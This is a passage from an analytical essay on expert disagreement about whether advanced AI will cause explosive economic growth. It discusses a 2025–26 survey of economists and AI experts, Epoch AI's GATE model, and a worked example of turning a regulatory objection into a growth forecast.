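Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth, but a sceptic can accept that and still think explosive growth unlikely. Besiroglu argued that anyone who says a shortage of some resource will stop rapid growth should show that the economy cannot do without it, that substitutes are extremely hard to find even with advanced technology, and that people cannot increase the supply about tenfold. This test is too strict for a sceptic who claims only that a shortage of copper, for example, might prevent explosive growth, though it is useful for judging a claim that the shortage certainly will.

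Clancy and the economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, both expected more proof from those who predict a break with the past. Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth* compares economic growth to the increase in the size of living things. Organisms stayed tiny for billions of years, and then their size increased faster and faster until there were dinosaurs. Anyone who had extrapolated that trend would now expect animals tall enough to touch the Moon. Davidson agreed that growth models may leave out important forces and made this clearer in the final version.

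Stating probabilities settles much of the argument over the burden of proof. Clancy concedes that explosive growth is possible, giving it a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the necessary AI arrives. If he accepted Besiroglu's 80 per cent chance of that AI arriving this century, his overall estimate would be 8 to 16 per cent, about the same as Davidson's minimum of 10 per cent. If he instead used the 30 per cent chance of timely human-level AI that Davidson used for that minimum, his estimate would be 3 to 6 per cent.

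Even if the two sides agreed on definitions, they would still disagree about whether the better guide is the past 150 years of steady growth in rich countries or the much longer record of accelerating world growth. Davidson gives weight to both, and more to the longer record when he looks further ahead. Clancy relies mainly on the past century because machines were already replacing workers then.

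### Growth of what?

GDP counts what people consume and invest in, so it can miss much of what AI systems do for one another. Korinek imagines two islands that trade. People on one sell oil to AIs on the other and buy amazing services in return. The AIs' output almost doubles every year, but the people's GDP grows slowly, and could even fall, because the AIs' services make up only a small part of what the people consume and the AIs' demand for energy makes it more expensive. Korinek called an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy "one of the central scenarios" for him personally.

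In this scenario, a forecaster who predicts explosive progress in AI and an economist who predicts modest GDP growth are both right, because they are measuring different things. How likely the scenario is depends partly on how scarce energy and other shared resources become. Korinek's later model with Suh, in which output grows by up to 18 per cent a year, describes what follows from full automation rather than what he expects, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind.

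Korinek also persuaded Davidson to reframe the argument. A draft of the report had focused on whether labour could grow with output. Korinek suggested asking more generally which inputs people can increase by reinvesting, and whether doubling those inputs more than doubles output. This framing gives both sides a condition to check. Korinek thought it was also the best use of growth models in forecasting AI, because economists could track whether the economy was getting closer to meeting the condition.

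### Have the participants changed their minds?

Besiroglu's next published estimate, which he and Erdil gave in their review three months after the debate, was 33 to 66 per cent. This was a little narrower than the range he gave at the end of the debate. Neither range includes Clancy's 10 to 20 per cent.

Jones later told Understanding AI that human-level robots could bring really rapid growth. This clarified his position more than it reversed it, since his review had already said that automating everything might in theory change the growth path. He doubted whether machines could do everything, and whether adding more of them would help. For example, doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city may just make traffic worse.

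In late 2023, Erdil, who had also reviewed Davidson's report, expected AI that could do any remote job to be about 40 years away. By 2025, when he compared forecasts on a podcast with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he had shortened his to about 30 years. He gave revenue as the main reason. He had expected leading AI companies to need about ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but by 2025 he thought they would do so in 2028 or 2029.

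Matthew Barnett expected economic growth to exceed 5 per cent a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil thought it would take about 35 years. Barnett was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would bring growth above 30 per cent. Erdil explained his longer timeline by arguing, as Clancy might have, that automating mathematics would not transform science by itself, because mathematics is one input to a process that probably has hundreds of bottlenecks.

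## Do the experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed very capable AI and still disagreed widely about growth. Cunningham explained the gap between the forecasts he compiled in 2025 differently: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services. Acemoglu and Korinek, for example, could agree on much of the theory and still make very different forecasts because they assume AI with different abilities.

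If Cunningham is right, experts who make the same assumptions about AI should forecast similar growth. Ezra Karger and his co-authors tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked people how fast the US economy would grow under three fixed descriptions of AI, and how likely each description was to come true.

### How the survey worked

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public completed the survey. About half of the AI experts worked in the industry and the rest in AI policy. The questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

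The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

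An ability counted only if AI matched people's current cost and reliability. The researchers also reminded respondents that the scenarios described AI's abilities, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses could delay its use.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14.0 per cent. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The "Overall" forecasts are not conditional on any of these scenarios, and the last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

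| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These results count against Cunningham's explanation. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability of moderate or rapid AI progress, 61 and 62 per cent respectively, according to a summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But when both groups assumed rapid progress, the AI experts forecast growth for 2045–49 nearly two percentage points higher than the economists did, and a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10 per cent or more.

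### Why the chance of rapid progress hardly matters to economists

The economists' median forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 per cent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate progress and 3.3 with rapid progress. Weighted by their average probabilities, these give

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches their overall forecast. Suppose an economist becomes much more optimistic about AI and moves 14 points of probability from slow to rapid progress. Her forecast rises by only about 0.2 points. If she keeps the original probabilities but decides that rapid progress would bring growth of 30 per cent, her forecast rises by 3.7 points.

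| Chance of rapid progress | Average growth if rapid progress means 3.3% | Average growth if it means 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.47% | 6.2% |
| 28% | 2.65% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 30% |

Even an economist certain of rapid AI progress would forecast growth of only 3.3 per cent. An economist can therefore adopt an AI company's view of AI almost completely and barely change her growth forecast.

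### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and his co-authors extended this comparison to each person's full range of forecasts. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts for each scenario. The rest of the calculation is equivalent to picking an economist at random, picking a scenario according to her probabilities, and drawing a growth rate from her curve for that scenario. For 2025–29, growth rates drawn this way have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

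The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it can be divided among four sources:

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
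| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all gave identical answers. The second and fourth rows show the disagreement between them. For 2025–29, disagreement about what a given kind of AI would do to growth accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about which kind will arrive. The pattern is the same among AI experts. For 2045–49, disagreement about the effect on growth accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about which kind of AI will arrive accounts for 0.4 per cent.

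Karger and his co-authors conclude that Cunningham was wrong about where the disagreement lies. But the result depends on how modest the growth forecasts are. In their calculation,

variance from disagreement about AI = variance of the probabilities × (growth gap)²

where the growth gap is the difference between average forecast growth with rapid progress and without it. The published shares imply a gap of about 1 percentage point. They also imply that economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a spread of less than 0.1 points of growth, compared with about 0.6 points from disagreement within scenarios.

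If the economists had all agreed that rapid progress would raise growth by 7 points, their disagreement about AI would have been about as large as their disagreement about its effects. If they had all agreed on 27 points, it would have been more than ten times as large. Cunningham's explanation would therefore fit a group whose members all accept the fast-growth models and disagree only about when capable AI will arrive.

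It does not fit a mixture of the two camps. If one economist in ten expected 30 per cent growth under rapid progress and the rest expected 3.3 per cent, nearly all the disagreement would be about the economy. The survey is good evidence that economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. It is harder to tell from the survey whether they would still think so if they had in mind the same machines as the forecasters.

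### How well do the scenarios hold AI constant?

The test works only if people who assume the same scenario have the same AI in mind, and the dates make this difficult. The first growth period, 2025–29, ends before the scenarios' deadline at the end of 2030. AI that first fits the rapid scenario in late 2030 could do little for average growth in that period, so the choice of scenario was unlikely to change the forecasts much.

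The second period has the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't cover AI after 2030. One economist could assume that progress then stops, and another that robots do nearly all work by 2035. If both expect the same AI in 2030, the calculation counts their different growth forecasts for 2045–49 as disagreement about the economy, even though they disagree about AI.

Each scenario also combines several abilities. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that two people could imagine different machines under the same label, which would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But this also suggests that some growth forecasts were for AI with weaker robots than the rapid scenario describes. That matters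 because, in the task model, physical work that machines can't do severely limits growth.

The researchers merged the slow and moderate progress scenarios for the calculation because they had asked for low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and overall. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter gave it less than a 17 per cent chance and a quarter gave it more than 60 per cent. Because the scenarios are merged, any effect of this disagreement on growth forecasts is counted as disagreement about the economy. However, the median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so separating them would probably move only about one of the 16.1 percentage points to disagreement about AI.

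The researchers also had to exclude between 11 and 21 per cent of economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers implied an impossible spread of outcomes if progress is not rapid. This can happen when someone gives rapid progress a high probability and a wide range of outcomes but makes a narrow overall forecast. The exclusions may have removed some of the economists for whom the choice of scenario mattered most.

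The researchers counted growth forecasts above 10 per cent as 10 per cent, though some experts had forecast much more, to keep extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. The cap does not affect the medians, but it removes most of the distance between a typical economist and someone who expects explosive growth. The squared distance from 3.3 per cent is about 16 times as large for a forecast of 30 per cent as for a forecast of 10 per cent.

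### Who answered, and what was on the screen?

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3 per cent completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and continent changed the results little, but the researchers could not adjust for the views of people who never replied.

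McCluskey, who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as a superforecaster, had expected AI experts to forecast growth five or ten times as high for 2050 (Bayesian Investor, *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026). He points out that the researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, including duplicates, and only 30 took part. He suggests that only employees who saw little prospect of a large effect may have been willing to spend the time. This is speculation, but with so few replies, the AI experts' median is weak evidence of what people at AI companies believe.

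The survey also showed a prominent chart of past growth beside the questions. US growth has been close to 2 or 3 per cent for so long that the chart may have drawn people towards that range, and Karger and his co-authors list this as a possible reason for the low forecasts. They did not survey a comparison group without the chart, so the size of any effect is unknown.

In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the questions to a second panel, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which included 54 economists. Their median chance of rapid progress was 20 per cent, twice the median in the main survey, but they forecast overall growth of only 2.5 per cent for 2025–29. Their forecast for 2045–49 with rapid progress was 4.0 per cent, half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. This second group of economists also expected fairly ordinary growth, though the same institute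 had recruited both groups.

### Does 3.5 per cent fit the rapid scenario?

The economists explained their forecasts in writing, and the researchers used a language model to identify and count the reasons, then checked the results by hand. The most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The economists also cited trade wars, climate change, ageing, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. For the rapid scenario, some added that growth could suffer from social unrest, an AI catastrophe or large numbers of people leaving the workforce.

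Some of these reasons explain why growth would be low in general, but not why rapid AI progress would add so little to it. Ageing, for example, lowers growth whether AI improves slowly or quickly. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–49 were 2.0 per cent with slow progress, where AI assists people, and 3.5 per cent with rapid progress, where it surpasses them at most tasks. An explanation has to account for why the difference is only 1.5 percentage points.

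Slow adoption does not by itself explain a growth forecast of 3.5 per cent. If the gains from AI arrived evenly over 40 years, an extra 1.5 points of growth a year would raise output by about 80 per cent in total. An economist who relies on slow adoption to reach 3.5 per cent must therefore also assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks would less than double output, even after firms had fully adopted it.

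Strong bottlenecks could produce a gain as small as the 80 per cent that the economists forecast. In the task model with σ at 0.3, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 1.3 if displaced workers stay idle and by 2.7 if they all move to other tasks. The forecast is equivalent to a multiple of 1.8, which lies between the two. If 90 per cent of tasks became free, the multiples would be 2.7 with idle workers and 27 with full reallocation, both too high. The forecast is therefore plausible if people keep roughly half of all tasks and many displaced workers struggle to find useful work.

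The other forecasts make that explanation less convincing. With rapid progress, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050, so most displaced workers who still wanted jobs would find them. The share of adults who work or look for work would fall from about 62 to 55 per cent. Spread over 25 years, that fall would reduce growth by about half a percentage point a year. Economists also expected workers to use generative AI in 62 per cent of working hours by 2050. Workers can use AI without their employers reorganising around it, but adoption that wide is hard to describe as a slow start.

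The assumption about cost matters too, because a firm gains little by replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same. If AI never became cheaper after 2030, the rapid scenario would add little to growth. But computing costs have been falling quickly. If they fell by 22 per cent a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel used, computing that cost as much as a worker in 2030 would cost about a fortieth of that by 2045. Robots would probably get cheaper more slowly.

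The survey has no growth question for 2030–44, so some economists who forecast 3.5 per cent growth for 2045–49 may have expected a boom in those years. One economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would depend on whether firms were still adopting AI or had already finished. Karger and his co-authors filled in the missing years with a straight line between the forecasts on either side, and calculated that rapid progress would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies.

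The forecasts of household income suggest that few economists expected a hidden boom, since income in 2050 would reflect any boom before then. The median economist expected the typical household to earn $100,000 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress, both in today's money. A boom that multiplied output several times could fit those figures only if nearly all the extra income went to the rich.

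The forecast therefore fits a world in which AI stops improving around 2030, or in which people keep doing about half of all tasks for decades. It's hard to reconcile with machines that surpass people at most tasks, keep getting cheaper and spread to most workplaces. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Leam, 2026) describes three economic scenarios from Anthropic, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. Unemployment reaches 12 per cent in the fastest one. The economists' forecast of 3.5 per cent falls between the two slower scenarios.

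### A participant who forecast 32 per cent

McCluskey had kept no record of his answers to the main survey, so he reported those he gave to the second panel in early February 2026. He put the chance of rapid progress at 49 per cent and of slow progress at 3 per cent. He forecast median growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11 per cent and a 90th percentile of 85 per cent.

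If he had accepted the economists' growth forecasts, he would have predicted growth of only 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s, even if he were certain that AI would progress rapidly. So most of his disagreement with them is about what happens after 2030.

Disagreement within a scenario can still be about AI rather than economics. McCluskey expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, because he thought slower progress would delay this by only a couple of years. The survey's method would count his disagreement with other participants as disagreement within scenarios, although much of it is about how capable AI will become. He suspects that they assumed AI would stop improving soon enough for them to avoid making an unusual forecast.

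He thinks the main disagreement about the period up to 2030 is over how quickly AI will spread, but he doubts that anyone can separate adoption from ability over longer periods. If AI can run most of a company, new companies staffed by AI could take customers from existing firms without waiting for those firms to reorganise. An economist who applies the history of electric motors to such AI implicitly assumes that it can't do this.

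McCluskey quotes an economist whose best case for 2050 was "material utopia for all". The economist put growth in that case at 20 per cent, adding that numbers become somewhat meaningless at that point. McCluskey objects that manufacturing can generally grow faster than 20 per cent a year, so the speed of building robots need not limit growth to that rate. He concludes that many of the survey's forecasts will prove about ten times too low.

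The upper end of his own forecast is also difficult to defend. Growth of 32 per cent a year for twenty years would multiply output about 260 times, but his 90th percentile would multiply it more than 200,000 times. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, people already use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so energy use could grow only about ten-thousandfold before matching it. Output at his 90th percentile would therefore require far less energy per unit of output, or production in space. He mentions growth beyond Earth as a possibility, but twenty years is very little time for it. His 10th percentile, an eightfold rise, avoids this problem and is still far above anything the median economist expected.

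### Would a common model settle it?

Verschuere and Cameron attribute the differences between forecasts to economists' methods. Their own model, which they describe in ProMarket, separates what AI can do from how quickly firms adopt it. They first estimate "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can do from start to finish. The estimates are about 12 per cent in construction, 68 per cent in information, technology and finance, and 75 per cent in customer service.

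They combine these shares with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people must still do a fifth of a job, the job can go at most five times as fast. This is the task model with σ at zero and workers who move to the remaining tasks. The limit is about 1.1 times the original speed in construction and 4 times in customer service.

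The model has four rates of change: how quickly AI learns to do tasks, how quickly firms give workers the tools, how quickly firms redesign work around them, and how quickly AI replaces workers. Verschuere and Cameron think the first rate matters least in the near term. Redesigning work drives productivity, and it is well behind the spread of the tools. They expect $1.5 trillion of their $2 trillion long-run gain to arrive within five years, which is roughly one percentage point of growth a year over that period and much less afterwards.

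Their account of the next five years supports Karger and his co-authors, because it gives adoption more weight than progress in AI. But the model assumes that each industry's limit does not rise as AI improves, because better software can't do physical work, satisfy regulators or build relationships. In the survey's rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory, so the limit of 12 per cent in construction would have to be much higher. Someone who expects such robots would reject the model's long-run forecast because she disagrees with it about AI, even if she accepted everything in it about how firms adopt technology.

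Verschuere and Cameron also disclose that they work for Liminal Capital, a trading firm that may hold shares in AI companies. Their forecast is modest by AI industry standards but higher than most of the economists' estimates in Cunningham's collection.

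## How can an objection be turned into a forecast?

An economist who says "regulation will slow this down" has named a cause and a direction. To turn her objection into a forecast, she can take five steps:

1. Name the mechanism by which the obstacle slows growth.
2. Choose the parameter that measures the strength of that mechanism.
3. Give the parameter a range, with a reason for each value.
4. Run a growth model at each value.
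5. Attach probabilities to the values, and to any event that the forecast assumes.

### A regulatory delay in five steps

Every number in this example is invented.

"Regulation" can mean several mechanisms. A limit on the computing power used for training would slow AI's progress, and a law that reserves certain jobs for people would cap output. A rule requiring official approval before AI works unsupervised would delay its use. If the economist means the approval rule, her parameter is the number of years between AI being able to do most jobs and being legally allowed to do them.

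She considers three values for the approval time. Approval might take three years if lawmakers see rival countries pulling ahead, or ten if agencies work through one industry after another. It might take twenty or more if a serious accident turns voters against AI and governments restrict it, as many did with nuclear power for decades.

Her model assumes that AI able to do most jobs exists at the start of 2030. The economy grows by 4 per cent a year until the law allows such AI to work, and by 20 per cent a year afterwards. With a delay of D years, average growth from 2030 to 2049 is

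(1.04^D × 1.20^(20−D))^(1/20) − 1

| Delay | Probability | Growth, 2030–39 | Growth, 2040–49 | Growth over all 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 4% | 20% | 11.7% |
| 20 years or more | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Weighted average** | | **7%** | **17%** | **11.9%** |

Without any delay she would have forecast 20 per cent, so her objection lowers her growth forecast by about 8 percentage points over the twenty years. The reduction is 13 points in the 2030s and only 3 in the 2040s. Two people who accept her table could therefore disagree about whether regulation matters much because they have different decades in mind.

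The table's figures are also conditional on capable AI arriving by 2030. If she gives that a 40 per cent chance and expects 2 per cent growth otherwise, her unconditional forecast averages 6.0 per cent with the delays and 9.2 per cent without them.

A critic can now change one number at a time. If he thinks the law will let AI do much office work from the start, he might raise the growth rate before approval from 4 to 8 per cent. The twenty-year average then rises from 11.9 to 14.0 per cent.

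The weakest part of the example is the sudden jump from 4 to 20 per cent. In a fuller model, both rates would depend on how much people invest, how fast they can build chips and which tasks still need people.

### How the GATE model works

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model is the largest attempt so far to combine the forecasters' view of AI progress with the economists' view of growth. It is the source of the 30 per cent forecast in Cunningham's collection. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) built it from three parts, for computing power, automation and the economy.

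The first part calculates how much computing power an investment buys. It measures this in effective compute, the number of calculations the chips perform, adjusted for software efficiency. The money can go into chips, hardware research or software research. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only new ones. Chips wear out at 30 per cent a year, and there are limits to how efficient research can make hardware and software.

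Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly. If x is the number of chips added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, then under the default settings each chip costs

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

times its normal price. Adding a tenth of the stock raises the price by about a third. Adding half the stock makes each chip 3.8 times as expensive, and adding as many chips as already exist makes each one ten times as expensive. For ordinary machines and buildings, an expansion of that last size raises the price by only half.

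The automation part converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do, which starts at 10 per cent. Under the default settings, AI can do every task once developers train a system with about 3 × 10^36 calculations, some 60 billion times as many as in the largest training run at the model's start. The share begins to rise when training reaches roughly a millionth of that total, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. Letting a system compute for longer on each task can make up for a training run up to about 300 times smaller.

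AI also needs computing power to do tasks. The model divides the available computing power by the amount each task requires, which gives a number of "digital workers". The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power as the easiest, so AI may be able to do a task long before there is enough computing power to do much of it.

In the economic part, output is

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and T combines all labour tasks, done by people or digital workers, as in the task model. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do act as bottlenecks. Displaced workers move freely to those tasks unless the user changes the setting. Technology outside AI, A, stays constant.

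A single planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. Investment produces more effective compute, which allows AI to do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment.

### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, put annual growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent, or roughly 6 to 60 per cent. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) related growth to the share of tasks AI can do.

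| Settings | Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | above 20% a year |
| Default | about 50–70% | above 30% a year |
| With three brakes | 40% | 12% a year |
| With three brakes | close to 100% | above 30% a year |

The three brakes are optional. One makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors share the benefits. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50 per cent chance that it stops at 30 per cent of tasks. The third keeps displaced workers from ever moving to other tasks.

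The growth rates in the table apply to an economy in which automation is still spreading. If it stopped at 30 per cent of tasks and σ were 0.6, even an unlimited number of digital workers would raise output to only about 2.5 times what people could produce without them. Growth of 20 per cent a year would reach that limit in five years. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit would be 1.7 times, and the same growth would reach it in less than three years. A sceptic can therefore accept that growth could briefly exceed 20 per cent with 30 per cent of tasks automated, and still expect it to fade if the next tasks prove much harder to automate.

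Some of the results are plainly wrong. By default the model predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output, whereas major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, according to the figures Erdil and colleagues used to set the model's starting point. Even when the model includes both undervalued research and uncertainty about automation, the planner still invests 15 per cent of world output.

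The predictions also depend on inputs that could be wrong by enormous factors. Training an AI capable of full automation could plausibly take anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 calculations. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, roughly the trend that Erdil and colleagues cite, the two ends of that range would be reached 16 years apart. The default efficiency of the best possible software is 10,000 times today's level in the paper's list of settings but 100,000 times in its explanation, with a range from 50 to 100 million times.

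### What the model's builders concluded

Potlogea and Ho offered the model for qualitative lessons, not precise predictions. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts that do not represent the institute's views. It also warns that the program can fail to find the planner's best choices, and advises users to check whether an odd result persists when they change a setting slightly.

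Potlogea and Ho concluded that growth accelerates more easily than they had expected, because bottlenecks between tasks slowed it less than they thought and the three brakes did not keep it near today's rate. They also concluded that investing far more in AI than today could be worthwhile, since the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do that work. In their view, nobody should be confident that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

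The first lesson from Erdil and colleagues depends partly on modelling choices that favour fast growth. They based σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits on σ. More importantly, the model assumes that AI can eventually do every task. Even when the planner in the model is unsure about this, full automation always turns out to be possible. The model shows that growth could become very fast on the way to full automation, but it can't be used to answer an economist who thinks that some essential tasks will always need people.

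A second, weaker lesson is that when a model recommends investing more than a hundred times what companies spend, either investors are making a huge mistake or the model omits something they can see. Potlogea and Ho mentioned future regulation, taxes and the unknown cost of robots as possible reasons for the gap, but could not tell which mattered most. They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little.

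### Criticism from outside

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of hardware and software but objected to its fixed σ. AI might at first do routine work that makes experienced people more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy. This objection is more damaging than a complaint about the 23 per cent figure, because it applies to the qualitative lessons the model was built to provide.

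Golub also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the results, and what would happen if AI created new tasks for people. He questioned the assumption that companies do too little AI research, since they ignore some of its dangers, even if they may also ignore some of its benefits to others.

Potlogea and Ho reported criticism from both directions. Sceptics pointed out that the model leaves out robots, the slow spread of technology and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers thought the model was too cautious because it has no rapid software feedback loop and no productivity growth outside AI.

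GATE could represent only part of the regulatory objection. A user can limit the size of training runs or tax chips, but the model has no setting for a law that requires human doctors or judges. The economist with the approval rule would have to add that herself.

### How can the same beliefs sound like opposite forecasts?

When a forecast assigns probabilities to several outcomes, people usually summarise it in one number, and their choice of summary can make identical forecasts appear to conflict. Suppose two economists both give a 70 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth, a 25 per cent chance of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of 30 per cent.

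The first reports the median, the value with half of the probability on either side. It is 2 per cent, so she says that she expects ordinary growth. The second reports the mean:

0.70 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.15

He says he expects growth to double. The two agree on every probability, yet a newspaper could present one as a sceptic and the other as an enthusiast.

A third economist with the same beliefs might average the size of the economy instead of its growth rate. If each rate lasted for twenty years, output would be 1.5, 2.7 or 190 times its starting level. The average is 11.2 times, equivalent to growth of 12.8 per cent a year. The 5 per cent chance of explosive growth contributes 9.5 of that 11.2.

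| Summary of the same beliefs | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Median growth rate | 2% |
| Mean growth rate | 4.15% |
| Rate that matches average output after 20 years | 12.8% |

The right summary depends on its purpose. The median suits someone who wants to know what a typical future looks like, while the mean gives more weight to unlikely outcomes with very large effects.

People can also disagree and still give the same median forecast. In the regulatory example, the economist gives a 60 per cent chance that capable AI will not arrive by 2030, in which case growth is 2 per cent. Her median is therefore 2 per cent with or without the regulatory delay, even though the delay lowers her mean by more than 3 percentage points. The median forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* could also miss differences of this kind, though the paper collected low and high forecasts too.

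The simplest remedy is to report the chance that growth will pass each of a few thresholds. All three economists would give a 30 per cent chance of growth of at least 5 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of growth above 10 per cent, so readers would see that they agree on these chances.

### What does putting numbers on an objection lose?

A model includes only the mechanisms somebody thought to write down and treats all others as having no effect. GATE, for example, counts all software progress as more effective compute. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the difference between making an existing ability cheaper and creating a new one. They also leave out shortages of training data, which could delay automation even if computing power were plentiful. An economist's vague remark about "unforeseen difficulties" at least allows for problems nobody has modelled.

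Some parameters have never been observed in the range that matters for the forecast. Estimates of σ, for example, come from economies where people still do much of the work. To guess how efficient software could become, Erdil and colleagues drew on the smallest system that might recognise 1,000 kinds of image, on the human brain and on recent progress. These are reasonable starting points, but none of them measures the limit for a system that can do every job.

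A computer also gives a precise answer even when its inputs are poor. If a result is the product of ten independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two, it is uncertain by a factor of about nine. GATE has more than forty parameters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls its solution method "clunky" and says the add-ons can make it especially unstable.

Modellers can also adjust a model until it gives the answer they expected. Potlogea and Ho worried that they would be doing this if they kept adding bottlenecks to bring GATE's growth down, so they made those bottlenecks optional. But leaving them out of the default settings is also a choice, and it produces the higher growth figures that people are most likely to quote.

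### Should an economist give a number anyway?

Economists can defend leaving out a number by citing Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. The prospects of a law that nobody has drafted, about machines that nobody has built, are a case of uncertainty. A published probability may be repeated without its caveats and influence people who would have done better to admit that they didn't know.

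Forecasters can answer that they admit their ignorance by giving a rough number with wide bounds. An economist who writes "between 3 and 20 years" tells readers more about what she doesn't know than one who writes "regulation will cause delays", unless she has made the range too narrow in order to look careful. Decisions also depend on numbers even when forecasters refuse to give them. A pension fund that plans for growth of 2 per cent, for example, has already assumed something about AI. Golub made a related point in favour of models like GATE, writing that its equations, however debatable, provide "a starting point to argue about".

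An economist who can't estimate a parameter can work backwards from the conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu did this when they asked how extreme an obstacle would have to be to prevent explosive growth. In the regulatory example, the delay would have to last about 12 years to keep average growth below 10 per cent over the twenty years, and almost 19 years to keep it below 5 per cent. The economist can then judge whether a 19-year delay is believable without assigning a probability to every possible delay.

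## What do the data of 2025 and 2026 show?

Hardly anyone predicted unusual growth by now. Arnon expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth in any year up to 2027. Among the forecasters, McCluskey expects explosive growth only from 2030, and Davidson's probability is for explosive growth by 2100. In GATE's default run, growth takes off by 2027, but the model's builders did not believe that result. Both sides therefore expected ordinary growth in 2026, so observing it does little to decide between them. Data on how firms use AI and whether it speeds up research are more useful, because the two sides' predictions about these differ sooner.

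### Three proposed tests

In a May 2026 commentary for AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk traced the differences among forecasts to three assumptions and proposed data that could test each one.

| Question | Evidence for fast growth | Evidence for slow growth |
|---|---|---|
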